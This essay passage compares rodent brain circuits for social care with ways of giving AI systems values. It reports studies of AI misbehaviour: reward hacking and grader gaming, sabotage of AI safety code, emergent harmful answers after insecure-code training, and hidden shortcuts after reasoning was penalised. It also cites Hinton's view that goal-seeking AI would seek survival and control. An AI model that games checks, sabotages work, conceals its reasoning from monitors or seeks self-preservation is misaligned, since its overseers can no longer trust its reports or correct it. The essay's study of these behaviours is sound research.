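Atlases that sort the cells of the whole mouse brain by the genes they use also support the division. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deep areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) proposes that this reflects Byrnes's two subsystems, because learning regions grow by repeating the same few units, while steering regions need specialised cells for each job. Swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit that times dozens of muscles and adjusts to breathing.

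The paper describes the pattern with power laws, in which the number of cell types is proportional to the number of neurons raised to some exponent. With a hypothetical exponent of 0.5, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have ten times as many types, and with an exponent of 1.2 it would have about 250 times as many. According to the paper, learning regions have exponents below 1 and steering regions have exponents above 1.

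The variety of cells in the hypothalamus is good evidence that genes specify a great deal about it, but weaker evidence that they specify social values there, because the same region also controls temperature, sleep and thirst. The uniformity of cells in the cortex doesn't show that it learns from scratch, since genes could in principle wire identical cells in different ways. The atlases were independent of Byrnes, but the interpretation was not, since the paper includes thanks to him for inspiring it.

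### From mice to people

The cell atlases behind this argument come from mice, as do most of the experiments that switch social behaviour on or off through the hypothalamus. The human hypothalamus is small, deep and hard to see with brain scanners. *Cellular Scaling Laws* cites a few cases in which stimulating the hypothalamus or midbrain made patients feel despair, shame or unusual generosity. These cases suggest that deep regions can produce complex social emotions in people too. But the patients were adults, and the stimulation may have set off feelings that depend on what they had learned over their lives.

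The general claim that people inherit some social drives through these regions is a reasonable extrapolation, especially since damage to the MPOA also disrupts care in marmosets. The compassion circuit has much less support from the rodent evidence. Byrnes based it largely on introspection and everyday human behaviour, and no one has yet found the cells it requires in either species.

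## Specifying or learning values in AI systems

Companies that build AI already have to decide how their systems should treat people, although nobody has found a compassion circuit in the human brain. They can write the values down. They can also write a reward function and let values form under it, much as a mouse that finds contact with pups rewarding learns to fetch them. A third option is to let the system learn values from examples of good behaviour and from people's feedback.

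Suppose a frightened user asks a chatbot about a lump in her neck. The company that built the chatbot could have given it a written value, such as an instruction to be honest and recommend seeing a doctor. It could have used a reward function that scores each conversation by whether the user later got treatment, leaving the chatbot to discover which replies achieve that. Or it could have taught by example, by showing the chatbot thousands of good replies to worried people or asking people which of two replies they prefer.

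### What laboratories do now

Companies combine all three approaches to train today's chatbots, which are language models. The model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human text, and further training then turns it into an assistant. For one 2025 model, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists instructions paired with responses, data on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, which is training with a reward function.

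| Training method | Where the values come from |
|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Examples, good and bad, from everyone who wrote the text |
| Imitating vetted responses | Examples the company chose |
| Preference training | A reward function learned from people's choices |
| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | A reward function that programmers wrote |
| Training on a published statement of values | Written values, which the model then has to learn |

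In preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and a second network learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices. The usual formula is:

chance that people choose A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, people should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The second network then serves as the reward function. Because this function is learned from the raters' choices rather than written by hand, it picks up their faults, and will reward flattery if they tend to prefer it.

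In January 2026 Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement. Even values that a company writes down reach the model through learning. Anthropic, for example, has Claude use the constitution to write example conversations and rank possible responses, which then become training data.

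Specifying values directly is more promising for language models than for animals. Genes cannot easily refer to a learned concept. A model trained on human text has already learned how people use the word "honesty", so Anthropic can refer to the concept by name. However, a model could understand a value without acting on it, much as mice isolated as adults could tell which stranger was stressed but still did not comfort a stressed mouse.

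### Hinton's call for AI mothers

The best-known proposal for a caring instinct in AI comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said companies should give AI "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton expects any intelligent AI that pursues goals to try to stay alive and gain more control, and that he doesn't think people should try to dominate it. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He said that an AI that isn't going to parent him is going to replace him.

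In 2026, Hinton was still calling for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because you can fire an assistant but not your mother (TechCentral.ie, 2026). He repeated the call at a summit in New York around the end of May, and TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具* (2026) reports that it started an argument among cognitive scientists.

He doesn't claim to know how to build such an instinct. In February a Canadian senator asked him what the government could do to encourage one, and he replied, "We don't even know if it is possible." In the same testimony, recorded in the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), he guessed that at most about 1 per cent of AI researchers were working on AI's threat to human survival.

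The instinct might also not last. In 2025 Hinton argued that most AI mothers would not want to get rid of it, because they would not want people to die. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he was asking whether a protective disposition could survive in a system able to change its own code.

His 2025 argument works only if the AI values the people themselves. A mother who wants her child to live would refuse a pill that stopped her caring, because she can foresee what would happen to the child, but one who wanted only to stop feeling anxious might take it. Researchers have struggled to tell whether mice groom injured cagemates to help them or to feel better themselves. Designers would face the same problem with an AI, and the answer would matter much more if the AI could rewrite itself.

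Real mothers are also a less reassuring model than Hinton suggests. Rat mothers' preference for pups over cocaine reverses as weaning approaches, and mouse mothers keep a working circuit for attacking pups. A recorded pup call can draw a mother to a loudspeaker, and an AI with an equally crude instinct might tend to the signs of human wellbeing and neglect the people. Hinton uses motherhood only as an example of willing care, but anyone who tried to copy the instinct would have to decide which of its features to leave out.

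### Does caring need a body?

The philosopher Paul Thagard replied that computers lack the biology that caring requires. In TechCentral.ie's summary, he argues that maternal instincts in people are tied to chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. The site's columnist agrees, and thinks people use the mother metaphor because engineers have no satisfying solution to the problem of controlling AI.

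The rodent evidence partly supports Thagard. Female mice need oestradiol and progesterone to become better carers during pregnancy. But these hormones only adjust how neurons respond, and voles can form pair bonds without the oxytocin receptor. If a molecule matters because of what it does, a program might do the same thing with a number that gives one signal more weight than another.

Thagard could still be right that a computer would feel nothing, but for safety, a machine's behaviour matters more than its feelings. People would be better off with an unfeeling machine that reliably protected them than with one that felt affection but let them die.

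A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a machine's simulated emotions are strategic. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes researchers who agree with Thagard about biochemistry but also raise this objection. An AI that learned to act kindly because kindness earned rewards might stop once the rewards stopped.

Researchers can test for this kind of strategy. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* examines why models exploit flaws in how a task is graded. Whether one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, did so depended on what it believed about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether it would get points for partial success. If a model's kindness depended on the same beliefs, that kindness would be poor evidence that the model cared.

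### Copying the brain's social rewards

Byrnes and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone think engineers could copy something more specific than motherhood. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* is about a future AI that learns and plans as a brain does. Its source code would have a slot where programmers could put any reward function they liked. He argues that the wrong reward function would make the AI indifferent to whether people live or die, and that no one yet knows the right one.

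One of Byrnes's arguments uses MuZero, a program that learns games by planning ahead. If its reward were always 0, it would produce random outputs forever and never start "fighting for justice". The same applies to the virgin mouse in the invented example if contact with a pup is worth 0 to her. Byrnes also points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, sociability and aggression, and expects people to have similar ones.

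The MuZero example shows that a learner needs some reward, but not that the reward has to be social. An AI rewarded for making money might learn to treat customers well. But it would have no reason to continue if cheating them became more profitable, so Byrnes's worry remains.

Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay on Byrnes's theory, argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have hardly explored the signals that train a network. Animals have many such signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that signal to different compartments of the brain's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal how closely each note matches the bird's memory of an older bird's song, and these signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. So an inherited rule can produce rewards based on something the animal has learned,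 and can apply only in some situations.

Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts, in order to copy how the brain teaches itself without copying the whole brain. Deer mice and oldfield mice would be good candidates, since breeding experiments have already identified regions of DNA that contribute to some of their differences. Marblestone thinks this approach could turn Hinton's "wacky-sounding idea" into a speculative research programme.

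Byrnes also concedes that his theory "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety" if language models can reach general intelligence without continual learning or an explicit model of the world. He further concedes that even if people perfectly understood how the human brain is steered, they might still not know how to steer a superintelligence.

### Simulated agents with a stake in each other

Small simulations can test whether a built-in social reward leads agents to help each other. In 2024 Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man trained simulated agents that each had to keep an internal state, such as energy, within safe limits. Some agents could observe their partner's state. Others had their own state linked to their partner's, so they became worse off when their partner was in trouble. In three simple environments, agents helped only when their states were linked. Observing a partner's distress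 was not enough to make them help, as was also true of the mice isolated as adults.

Concern for others can also make cooperation less risky to attempt. Suppose two hunters get 4 points each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who tries for a stag alone gets 0, and one who goes for a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If the partner goes for the stag with probability *p*, joining in earns 4*p* points on average, so a selfish hunter should do it only if *p* is above 75 per cent.

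Now suppose the hunter values the average of both scores. Going for the stag is worth 4 if the partner joins in and 1.5 if the partner takes a hare. Going for the hare is worth 1.5 if the partner tries for the stag alone and 3 if both take hares. The stag is then the better choice whenever:

4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) > 1.5*p* + 3(1 − *p*)

This is true if *p* is above 37.5 per cent, half the earlier figure. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer tested the idea with learning agents in 2017. The group was more likely to settle on cooperation when they made even one agent care about its partner's reward.

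The kind of social motive built into an agent also matters, because a motive that works well in one setting can do little in another. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards. Disliking having more than others helped in a game about cleaning a shared river. In a game about overharvesting apples, it helped if agents disliked having less, because they punished those who took too much.

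All these agents received an exact number for how well the others were doing. No such number exists for people, so a designer would have to estimate their welfare from what they say, do or choose. Mice also rely on indirect signs, such as squeaks, smells and touch, and the touch of a cloth tunnel can partly satisfy a lonely mouse's need for company. A capable AI that relied on similar signs would have many more ways than a mouse to produce them without improving anyone's welfare.

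### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers can test more directly in language models what happens when a company trains the wrong behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave people. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on selected questions, while the original model never did.

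Insecure code alone did not cause the change. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model gave ordinary answers to other questions. The change apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant. An assistant that secretly sabotages a user's program is malicious, and the model had learned from human text how malicious characters behave. A team at OpenAI later found a pattern of activity in the affected models that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

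Training Betley's model on one bad act also affected conduct that seemed unrelated, which differs from much of the rodent evidence. For example, vasopressin made oldfield mice build worse nests without changing how they licked or retrieved their pups. A language model's values may be less separable than a mouse's because the model learned them from text about people, in whom some traits tend to go together.

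Later in 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic got a similar result from a flawed reward function. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became willing to cooperate with malicious users. When the team asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary preference training then made it behave well in conversation, but not when it carried out tasks as an agent.

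When the team told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, although it still cheated almost every time. The reward function was unchanged. The values a language model forms therefore depend on both the reward and what the rewarded behaviour means in the text the model has learned from.

### A penalty in the wrong place

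Google accidentally showed how a model can seem to improve while getting worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

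During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the silent ones roughly quadrupled:

(1.26 × 36.4) ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1

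In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the mentions stopped. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, so the size of the effect could differ in a larger one.

Anyone who monitored only the model's written reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest. Google now uses this episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Experiments on mice can mislead in a similar way. Silencing the urocortin-3 neurons stopped many virgin males from attacking pups, but the males did not start to care for them.

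### Human text in place of inherited rewards

Rodents start life with rewards that natural selection has tuned over many generations, whereas language models start with text written by people who inherited social drives. A model can therefore imitate the behaviour those drives produce without inheriting them itself. Chatbots already give comfort and good advice, which undermines the simplest argument from mice to machines, that a machine without an inherited drive to care could never learn to treat people well.

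Byrnes accepts that imitation helps language models follow instructions in a common-sense way, but he doesn't expect it to help an AI that learns mainly from rewards. Such a system looks for solutions nobody has thought of, and he sees no principled difference between a clever solution and a loophole. The cheating model at Anthropic supports his view, since its problems began when reinforcement learning rewarded a loophole. However, companies now train the same model with both imitation and rewards, so his two classes of AI are less separate than he suggests.

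The psychologist Alison Gopnik recommends looking at the parents, grandparents and teachers who raise children for help with making AI do what people want. The text a model trains on is the nearest thing it has to an upbringing, and researchers can change it. In early 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues trained fairly small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about AI that behaved well cut the models' rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent, and adding documents about AI that behaved badly raised it. Later training the models to be good assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

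This resembles a fostering experiment, with the advantage that the researchers knew everything the models had read. The models probably learned what an AI is supposed to be like, whereas rat pups can be affected by extra licking without learning anything about mothers. The two results are similar only in that early experience can have effects that outlast later training.

### Which lessons from rodents still apply

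How much the rodent evidence matters depends on whether an AI gets its values mainly from text or mainly from a reward function.

| Finding in rodents | AI that learns mainly from text | AI that learns mainly from rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Something about pups is rewarding before practice | Weak guide, since text supplies examples of care | Strong guide, since concern for people has to start from some reward |
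| A crude cue can train a detailed response | Applies to preference training | Applies, along with the risk that the AI pursues the cue |
| Hormones and age determine when care appears | Little relevance after training ends | Relevant if the AI keeps learning |
| Noticing distress and acting on it are separate | Applies | Applies |
| Experience affects who gets help | Probably applies, through the choice of text and raters | Probably applies |

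Even where an inherited reward is a good guide, designers shouldn't copy it unchanged. Natural selection has tested rodents' rewards on far more animals than any company could simulate, but it favoured the rewards that led to the most offspring. This can favour both devoted mothers and males that kill other males' pups. Byrnes's proposed circuit for compassion would also produce spite. An engineer who copied it would want to remove the spite, but nobody knows whether the compassion would work without it.

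The timing of care has no close equivalent in current language models. A chatbot has to treat people well from its first day in use, and Asterisk notes that a model's store of knowledge is fixed once its training ends. Timing would matter in an AI that kept learning. A value that the designers checked on the first day might no longer pick out the same things a year later, much as the frozen predictor in Byrnes's imaginary gosling gradually stops recognising the gosling's mother.

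The separation between noticing, wanting and acting is the easiest lesson to apply because it concerns how to test a system and doesn't depend on how its values arose. Researchers who measured only pup retrieval could miss a change in grooming, and anyone who tested the Anthropic model only in conversation would have missed its sabotage. A laboratory can check whether a model recognises that someone is in trouble, helps when helping makes its assigned task harder, and still helps when it believes nobody is watching.

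Language models would also allow a stricter deprivation experiment than rodents do. Even the rats that Fleming's group reared artificially had spent their first few days with a mother. Researchers could train a model on text with nearly all descriptions of kindness removed, then reward it for improving the welfare of simulated companions. If the model went on to help strangers in new situations, a social reward would have produced general concern with almost no human examples to copy. If it learned only to raise the companions' welfare scores, that would be evidence that general concern in language models depends largely on examples in human text.
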